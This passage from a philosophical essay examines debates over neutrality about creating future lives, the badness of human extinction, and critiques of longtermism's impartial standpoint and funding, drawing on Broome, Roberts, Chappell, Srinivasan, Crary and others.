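Steele is less sure that neutrality must be abandoned. She thinks Broome assumes an extreme version, on which only gains and losses to particular people count. A neutralist who compares populations of the same size by their total well-being gets a less greedy theory, and the offsetting it allows won't always apply to real choices, such as those about the climate. But in an abstract published by the Institute for Futures Studies (2022), she says that under neutrality enough extra future lives can still offset an extreme deterioration in present ones. Our predictions about future people therefore matter morally when we decide what to do for people alive now. She advises critics to dispute longtermists' empirical assumptions rather than rely on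 neutrality.

Steele returned to the subject in a chapter of the volume that Greaves and colleagues edited. A student's response to the chapter, *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, quotes her definition of neutrality, which covers any life with positive welfare. Under that definition, adding such lives doesn't make the world better, however wonderful they are.

On greedy neutrality, though, adding happy people can offset a loss but not outweigh it. This affects Setiya's choice between saving a million people and slightly reducing the risk of extinction. Letting the million die is the better option on the total view, but at most not worse on greedy neutrality. Setiya could then say that we should save the million because they will suffer if we don't, while nobody suffers from never being conceived. But if neutrality is greedy, he can't say that saving them clearly makes the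 world better.

### Losses to people who never exist

Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, accepts that Broome has defeated unrestricted neutrality and defends a restricted version. She counts a person as suffering a loss whenever some available option would have been better for them, and proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in that outcome at some time. On her view, people who never exist still matter morally, but the loss of never existing does not make a world worse.

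Suppose all three outcomes in the table are available. Cara exists in Unequal and loses 2 there, so her loss counts against it. Ben's loss of 1 in Equal counts against that outcome too. Only Cara loses in Small, and her loss doesn't count because she never exists there. Nothing counts against Small, so it can be the best of the three, as most people would expect. Broome's argument fails at its first step, because adding Cara at level 1 is no longer neutral when she could have had 3.

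The repair has a drawback because Roberts treats neutral outcomes as *exactly* as good as each other, whereas Setiya says they are on a par. In the migraine case, the child conceived later would be a different child, so no available option would have been better for the one with migraines. Having either child then seems exactly as good as having no child, and MacAskill's contradiction returns. In *Scholarship*, Roberts reports that in her 1998 book she found two versions of the non-identity problem safe to set aside and the results of a third "not implausible". Her restricted neutrality depends on some such answer to the problem.

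She is replying to Jeff McMahan, who thinks human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. In one of his cases, we could populate a distant planet where many people would have excellent lives and a much smaller number would have lives worse than nothing. If misery counts against creating people but happiness doesn't count in favour, it seems we must leave the planet empty. The same reasoning applies to Earth, because any long human future will include some miserable lives. Neutralists who meant only to deny that extinction is worse than survival could end up saying that extinction is better.

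Roberts answers by considering each possible settler separately. Each has a very good chance of a happy life and a small chance of a terrible one, and parents may take that kind of gamble for their own child. So we may populate the planet, and no one's happiness has to compensate for anyone else's misery. But she still ranks a world in which some settlers are miserable below one in which the planet stays empty. On her view, we have a right to continue the species, but we can't claim that doing so makes the world better.

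### Utopia and the barren rock

Chappell thinks that concession is far too large. If added lives never make the world better, he argues, a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for people already alive could make up for the extinction of all future generations. He asks anyone who finds that trade appealing to imagine that Cleopatra made it two thousand years ago and that none of us was ever born.

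Chappell thinks neutrality doesn't even deal with the repugnant conclusion very well. It stops us from saying that the huge drab population is better than the flourishing one, but it puts the two on a par instead of ranking the flourishing one higher. He thinks we should look for a theory that ranks utopia above both the drab world and the rock. Treating only mediocre lives as neutral wouldn't be enough, because utopia would then be better than the rock but still on a par with the drab world. The only hope he sees is a theory on which each extra life adds less value the more lives there are, or possibly perfectionism, which gives special weight to excellence.

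Chappell's other argument compares adding lives with adding time to one life. Nobody is neutral between dying tomorrow and living another forty happy years. The repugnant conclusion also has a version within a single life, since a long enough series of barely pleasant moments would contain more total well-being than a century in utopia. Most of us would still choose the century. We aren't neutral about extra time, so we need some other theory of how quality trades off against quantity to explain that choice. Chappell suggests using the same theory for populations.

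Roberts's distinction gives neutralists a good reply to the first half of this. Someone who dies tomorrow exists and loses forty years, but when a life never begins, there is nobody who loses it. The distinction helps less with the second half. If a theory holds that drab moments can't add up to a century of bliss, it might well also let us hold that drab lives can't add up to blissful ones. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion would then no longer be a reason to accept neutrality, and Setiya would need to defend neutrality on its own merits, as a claim about what we owe to people who may never exist.

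Broome suggests that part of the intuition may survive as a claim about our responsibilities rather than about value. Perhaps a couple who could have a happy child would make the world better by doing so, but do nothing wrong if they choose not to. Chappell also prefers this approach. A person may be entitled to keep both kidneys, but that is no reason to deny that the people who need a transplant matter. A critic of longtermism who takes this approach has to accept that the expected-value calculation may measure value correctly, and argue that we are not required to produce as much value as we can.

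### Valuing humanity without counting lives

Many people who find neutrality attractive also think extinction would be terrible, and the deaths may not be their only reason. In an example from Jonathan Glover, everyone takes a pill that gives them the best possible life but makes them infertile, so humanity ends without anyone being killed. McMahan thinks this would be worse than humanity continuing, because of all the people who could have had good lives.

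Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a different reason. He contrasts the view that we should maximise the number of happy lives with the view that humanity itself has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. On the second view, trying to sustain humanity is the right response to something valuable that already exists, much as we might try to preserve a wonder of nature. Long Now Boston quotes a passage with a related view, that what matters is that the human story continues, and that it has unfinished business such as injustice and ignorance.

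This gives neutralists a reason to refuse the pill. Whether humanity's future holds eight trillion or eighty trillion lives, there is still one humanity to preserve, so a higher population estimate doesn't make the reason stronger and can't make it outweigh everything else. But the reason doesn't settle how many present lives we should be willing to give up to preserve humanity. It also offers little help with Chappell's barren rock, because it is a reason to preserve something that exists, not to create it where it never existed.

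### When 99 per cent die

A comparison from the last pages of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, recounted in The New York Review of Books, shows the disagreement most clearly. Parfit asked readers to consider world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Almost everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst, but they disagree about whether the gap between peace and the first war is larger than the gap between the two wars.

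With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99 per cent of them would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. Extinction would kill those 80 million too. If only deaths count, the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war is 99 times as large as the gap between that war and extinction. If the survivors would eventually have had eighty trillion descendants, and each of those lives counts as much as a death prevented, the second gap is about ten thousand times as large as the first. Setiya thinks many people would judge the first gap to be larger. On Frick's view, the second gap could be larger than the number of deaths suggests, but how much larger would not depend on the number of descendants.

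Greedy neutrality is also a problem for Setiya. The survivors of the war would have a different number of descendants from the people who would have lived in peace, so greedy neutrality could keep the 7.92 billion deaths from making the outcome worse, as it did with the harm to the victims of climate change. Steele similarly argues that peace and extinction are plausibly incommensurable under neutrality, although peace is a huge gain for everyone now alive. Setiya needs a less greedy theory to say with confidence that peace is better. Roberts's theory would work, because the people who die in the war exist and lose by it.

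Setiya also objects to MacAskill's tone. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Population ethics*, he says the most alarming thing about MacAskill's approach is "how little he is alarmed". A study that MacAskill commissioned found that society would probably survive even a nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of us. Someone could accept that forecast and still think the war would be the worst thing that ever happened, and the total view counts billions of early deaths as an enormous loss. The complaint is stronger when applied to priorities, because someone who accepts the ten-thousand-to-one ratio would rather remove a small chance of extinction than a much larger chance of a war from which we would recover.

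Survey results partly support Setiya's view of the gaps. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in samples of the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought we need to prevent human extinction, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes us out but allows recovery. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species.

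This doesn't test neutrality, because a participant could think that added lives are good and still have been thinking mainly about the people who would die. The result for animals suggests that what people attend to affects their judgments. Perhaps they think of an animal species as something to preserve, and of humanity as a large number of individuals. If so, their concern for an animal species is closer to Frick's reason for preserving humanity than to MacAskill's.

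## Whether the impartial standpoint is neutral

Longtermists think it is only fair that their calculation ignores who is doing it and whose children benefit. MacAskill, quoted in UnHerd, writes that, impartially considered, future people "should count for no less, morally, than the present generation". Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called this standpoint the point of view of the universe. Critics suspect that it is particular to some people in Oxford and Silicon Valley.

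Critics who call longtermism parochial may mean that longtermists are a narrow group of people, that their view serves the group's interests, or that the view treats one contested outlook as if it were everyone's. A headcount can show that the group is narrow. It is harder to show that interests explain the view, because we can't tell from a list of donors what anyone would believe without the money. To show that the view itself is parochial, a critic has to find a premise that people outside the tradition can reasonably reject.

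Only the objection to longtermism's content could show that it is false. Its supporters could be a narrow group, or benefit from the view, and still be right. A few nineteenth-century Europeans were right about germs, and a surgeon who profits from an operation may still be right that the patient needs it.

### Members and money

In 2015 Srinivasan described effective altruism as a "rather homogenous movement of middle-class white men". In a 2022 survey of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, about two-thirds of respondents were men and about three-quarters were white. This calls for caution because people with similar backgrounds may all miss the same mistake. The obvious remedy is to recruit more widely.

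Several effective altruist organisations have made diversity a goal, but the philosopher Alice Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, doubts that recruitment will help, because she thinks their framework has no room for newcomers who believe that moral thought always depends on a perspective. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) objects mainly to the content of longtermism, and writes that her objections are "not at base" about its origin among white men at an elite university.

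Longtermism's financial ties are well documented. The charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, had committed $14 million to MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to another organisation he advised. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, reproduces text messages in which MacAskill recommended FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to Elon Musk as a partner in buying Twitter. Crary (2026) updated the charge in an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. She argued that longtermism lets the leaders of AI companies treat the harm they do now as minor beside a glorious future, and that AI billionaires fund the institutes that develop the view.

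Some of her own evidence counts against her claim. Her largest figure is the $650 million that Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute in 2021, but Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency rather than AI. The institute later published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which an AI company would be unlikely to fund. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Eric Schliesser, a severe critic of MacAskill, can't rule out that donors' values shaped longtermism, but he prefers another explanation. MacAskill relies on economic models in which a shrinking population produces fewer researchers and progress stalls. AI could do the research instead, which would explain his interest in it. Donors may still influence which arguments get developed and heard, so it is worth looking for good objections that nobody has paid to develop.

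### The women in Addis Ababa

Srinivasan's argument about content begins with MacAskill's visit to a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, an injury that often results from obstructed labour. He hugged some of the patients, and they thanked him for coming. He later considered giving to the foundation that supports the hospital, although his money would help people more elsewhere, but decided against it. He wrote that it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem up close, and that he would have had different personal connections if he had visited another shelter. He thought favouring these women would be unfair to the people he could have helped more.

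Srinivasan agrees that MacAskill met the women by chance, but points out that we also have our family, friends and neighbours by chance. She thinks a chance connection can become a real reason once it is part of someone's life, and that even a brief hug might be enough. She also finds MacAskill's appeal to fairness too easy, because it is just as unfair to the women that their condition costs too much to be "worth" funding. She argues that he is trying to leave his own point of view, where all ethical action takes place. She suggests that if kindness and responsibility look doubtful from the point of view of the universe, the fault may lie with that point of view.

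The argument works best for friendship. Suppose you could spend the evening consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. A moderate effective altruist would let you stay with your friend if you do enough good at other times. Srinivasan replies that this misses the reason for staying, which is that your friend is in distress. She seems right, but it is less clear that hugging a patient on a hospital ward gives a donor the same kind of reason to help her. Foreign visitors go to some hospitals and not others, and a woman with a fistula in a town they never visit could fairly complain if another woman was helped because she had met a donor.

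Partiality is also shaped by local history, and societies disagree about how much people owe to cousins, clans or fellow citizens. When the rich look after their own, the poor have to do the same with much less. Impartial concern is far older than the longtermism developed in Oxford. More than two thousand years ago in China, the followers of Mozi defended impartial care against Confucians, who put family first.

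MacAskill also describes his standpoint in more human terms. A reviewer for AIER, an American free-market think tank, quotes his remark that morality is largely about "putting ourselves in others' shoes". On this description, an impartial person takes up many points of view in turn, beginning with their own, without needing a view from nowhere.

### Caring about people we can't imagine

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that our personal ties to present people don't defeat longtermism. We have no such ties to people who will live in a million years, and it is harder to empathise with them. But he thinks we ought to care a good deal even about living strangers with whom we have no connection, and that the chance to help a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything. He therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive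 today.

One reason is authenticity. Riedener thinks it is inauthentic to act for the sake of a value you don't genuinely appreciate, as when someone who has lost their sense of taste compliments the chef on the soup. He assumes that a good life consists partly of things such as friendship, art and achievement, and that these will be radically different in the far future. People might enjoy "schmusic", performed by moving magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. We couldn't appreciate schmusic, and we probably can't describe the real goods of the far future. We would have to promote them without knowing what they were, which Riedener compares to celebrating Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* without knowing whether it is a book or a painting.

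Riedener's other reason is about what makes a life meaningful. In his example, Egan donates to a sperm bank, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Even if Egan could have predicted this, Imani's life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because it reflects Djamila's care and character. Someone who pays for AI safety research today is like Egan, but much further removed from the person who benefits.

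Riedener argues that caring about authenticity when lives are at stake need not be self-indulgent. He gives the example of Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools. She could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms. If she stays in politics, she may be thinking of Eritrea's girls rather than herself.

This is a good answer when the difference is slight, but when it is enormous, Riedener has to say that some demands are unreasonable however many people would benefit. He says this about a life in which far-future effects decide every choice, so his argument is only against strong longtermism.

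Riedener's argument from authenticity also depends on how strange the future will be. In his example, a longtermist project has a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10<sup>24</sup> people. If there is even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that those people will live much as we do, the expected number of lives like ours is still a hundred billion. Riedener thinks the chance that they will live like us is very small, and adds that his argument about meaning would hold anyway. But authenticity gives us little reason to ignore future misery, because we have some idea what it would be like for our descendants to be tortured or enslaved, even though we may have no idea what they will enjoy.

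Setiya connects morality with humanity more directly, saying in a sentence that City Journal quotes that morality is made for us and that "it rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share". If he is right, the universe has no moral point of view for us to adopt, and the longtermist's standpoint is a mistake. Setiya's alternative is still universal in one sense, because everyone alive shares a common humanity. His view also doesn't imply that only humans matter, since we can have human reasons to spare animals pain. Setiya would need a further argument to show that we have no such reasons to care about digital minds, which the largest estimates of the future population include.

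### Whose judgment goes into the number

Srinivasan calls quality-adjusted life-years "a universal currency for misery", but somebody has to judge how bad each condition is, and arithmetic can't settle whose judgement to use. Dialysis patients rate a year of their lives at 0.56 of a year in full health, while people who don't need dialysis predict 0.39. Ten more years on dialysis are therefore worth 5.6 healthy years or 3.9, depending on whom we ask. Perhaps the patients know better, or perhaps, as Srinivasan suggests, they have forgotten how much better life was before.

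Still, a hospital with a fixed budget has to choose between treatments. If it refuses to compare them, it may keep paying for whatever it paid for last year, and that choice expresses values too.

Srinivasan's contrast between estimating the value of a political career and estimating the value of a revolution also suggests that the method favours conventional choices. Crary describes a similar "measurability bias" among charities. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, an effective altruist group, recommended eight organisations that worked on farmed animals. Six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two concentrated on changing the system. The group explained that it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term effects.

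Defenders of effective altruism reply that this is a fault in practice that better research can correct. Crary cites Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, who want effective altruists to use history and political theory to judge social movements. Srinivasan concedes that effective altruists could also count justice and dignity. Longtermists can't blame a lack of data for leaving out revolution, because anyone prepared to estimate the number of uploaded minds can estimate the effects of a revolution. If they don't, it is more likely because they hadn't thought of revolution or didn't want one.

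Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, finds the same gap in MacAskill's history of abolition. MacAskill gives a leading part to Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker campaigner, but doesn't mention Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. MacAskill explains that he wanted to study the surprising parts of the story, and that slaves resisting slavery is not surprising. His approach is sensible for investigating whether abolition might never have happened, but it is a poor way to learn how to bring about moral change, because an unsurprising cause can be decisive.

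### Whether injustice is visible from nowhere

Crary believes that better measurement cannot solve the problem. She draws on the mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who allowed that some real features of the world are visible only to people with the right sensibility. If values are like that, a detached observer sees less than an involved one. Crary applies this to ideals such as equality, which a society can appear to satisfy from the position of its elite. In her 2023 essay she adds that understanding what anti-racist or Indigenous movements are protesting requires knowing the history of the institutions involved, and that those institutions work partly by hiding the suffering they cause.

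She concludes that it makes no sense to speak of doing the "most good". Following Foot, she treats benevolence as one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what they are owed. When justice requires us to help fewer people, she says, the outcome isn't worse, because there is no moral standard outside justice and benevolence by which to judge it worse.

Crary is right that effective altruism isn't neutral between moral theories. She quotes Jeff McMahan, who defended it in 2016 as "independent of any theoretical commitments". But anyone who ranks charities by the good they do is committed to thinking that those goods can be ranked.

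Crary's claim that abstraction hides injustice is less convincing. She reports in a footnote that MacAskill calls the damage climate change may do to poor tropical countries, which have contributed least to it, a "colossal injustice", and she complains that he then sets aside the question of how to respond. That may be a serious failing, but he did recognise the injustice. An impartial person can learn about oppression from the people who suffer it and then give it great weight. Crary needs to show either that such knowledge can't be passed on or that justice isn't something to be weighed against other goods. Foot's view supports the second claim, but her view is at least as contested as anything in longtermism.

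Longtermists can deal with contested views using MacAskill's approach to moral uncertainty, which is to give several moral theories some credence and weigh their verdicts, so that nobody relies entirely on a favourite. This can help when the theories all rank outcomes but rank them differently. It doesn't help much with Crary's view, because she denies that there is any overall quantity of good to rank outcomes by. People also have to choose the credences, and those who find the total view plausible will give it plenty of weight.

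### Shaping values without consent

MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. He thinks advanced AI could preserve one set of values for millions of years. Schliesser asks who gave longtermists the authority to act as humanity's legislators. He notes that most of MacAskill's examples of values that lasted for centuries spread through conquest, which should make anyone wary of trying to make values last.

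Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads MacAskill as saying nearly the opposite, that we should keep our values open to change because later generations will probably understand morality better than we do. People who don't exist yet can't consent to anything, so parents and governments shape the values of the future without permission, as does everyone who leaves things as they are.

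Schliesser's objection is stronger if we apply it to people alive now. Keeping the future open requires institutions that prevent any one power from imposing its values, and he complains that MacAskill says little about them. In *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, Schliesser (2023) also worries about how governments might use a theory that favours larger populations. MacAskill opposes limits on contraception and abortion, but Schliesser thinks this still allows policies that encourage some groups rather than others to have children.

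Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a similar problem about the study of existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field's most influential approach relies on a moral worldview that doesn't represent most of humanity, and they want more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take. Here it does matter that longtermists are a narrow group, because even if their theory is true, it may not give them the right to act on it for everyone else.

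In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future could be pleasant and still lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake, such as one about digital minds. If so, much depends on whose values prevail. MacAskill suggests aiming for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society could find its own way to a very good future. This is a more modest aim than designing a utopia, but people would still have to agree on what viatopia requires.

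### Posterity in other traditions

Concern for future generations is also found in non-Western traditions. Under the Great Law of Peace of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of Indigenous nations in North America, leaders must keep the coming generations in mind, and the Onondaga faithkeeper Oren Lyons has described this as a duty to consider the seventh generation. MacAskill cites both in his book. In *Moral Obligations Towards Future Generations in African Thought* (2012), the philosopher Kevin Behrens finds the related ideas that past, present and future generations share the land, and that we should show gratitude to the ancestors who preserved it by preserving it in turn.

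If longtermism universalises anything, it must be the idea that we should add up value and produce as much of it as possible. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, quotes MacAskill's remark that "more of a good thing is better" and connects it with a consumer society's belief that bigger is better. The resemblance doesn't refute the idea of maximising value, but neither the Haudenosaunee principle nor Behrens's account depends on that idea. The Haudenosaunee principle covers seven generations, or 175 years at 25 years per generation, while a million years contains 40,000 generations. A duty to hand on the land in good condition is much the same whether ten billion people will inherit it or ten trillion, but in the longtermist calculation the larger number makes preserving it a thousand times as valuable.

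A longtermist can reply that numbers must matter to some extent. If we could save only one of two rivers, and one would supply water to a thousand times as many descendants as the other, people in almost any tradition would have a reason to save the river that supplies more people. But they could accept this and still deny that a large enough number of descendants outweighs everything we owe to people alive now. Some philosophers trained in the same tradition as MacAskill, including Curran and Riedener, also deny that it does.
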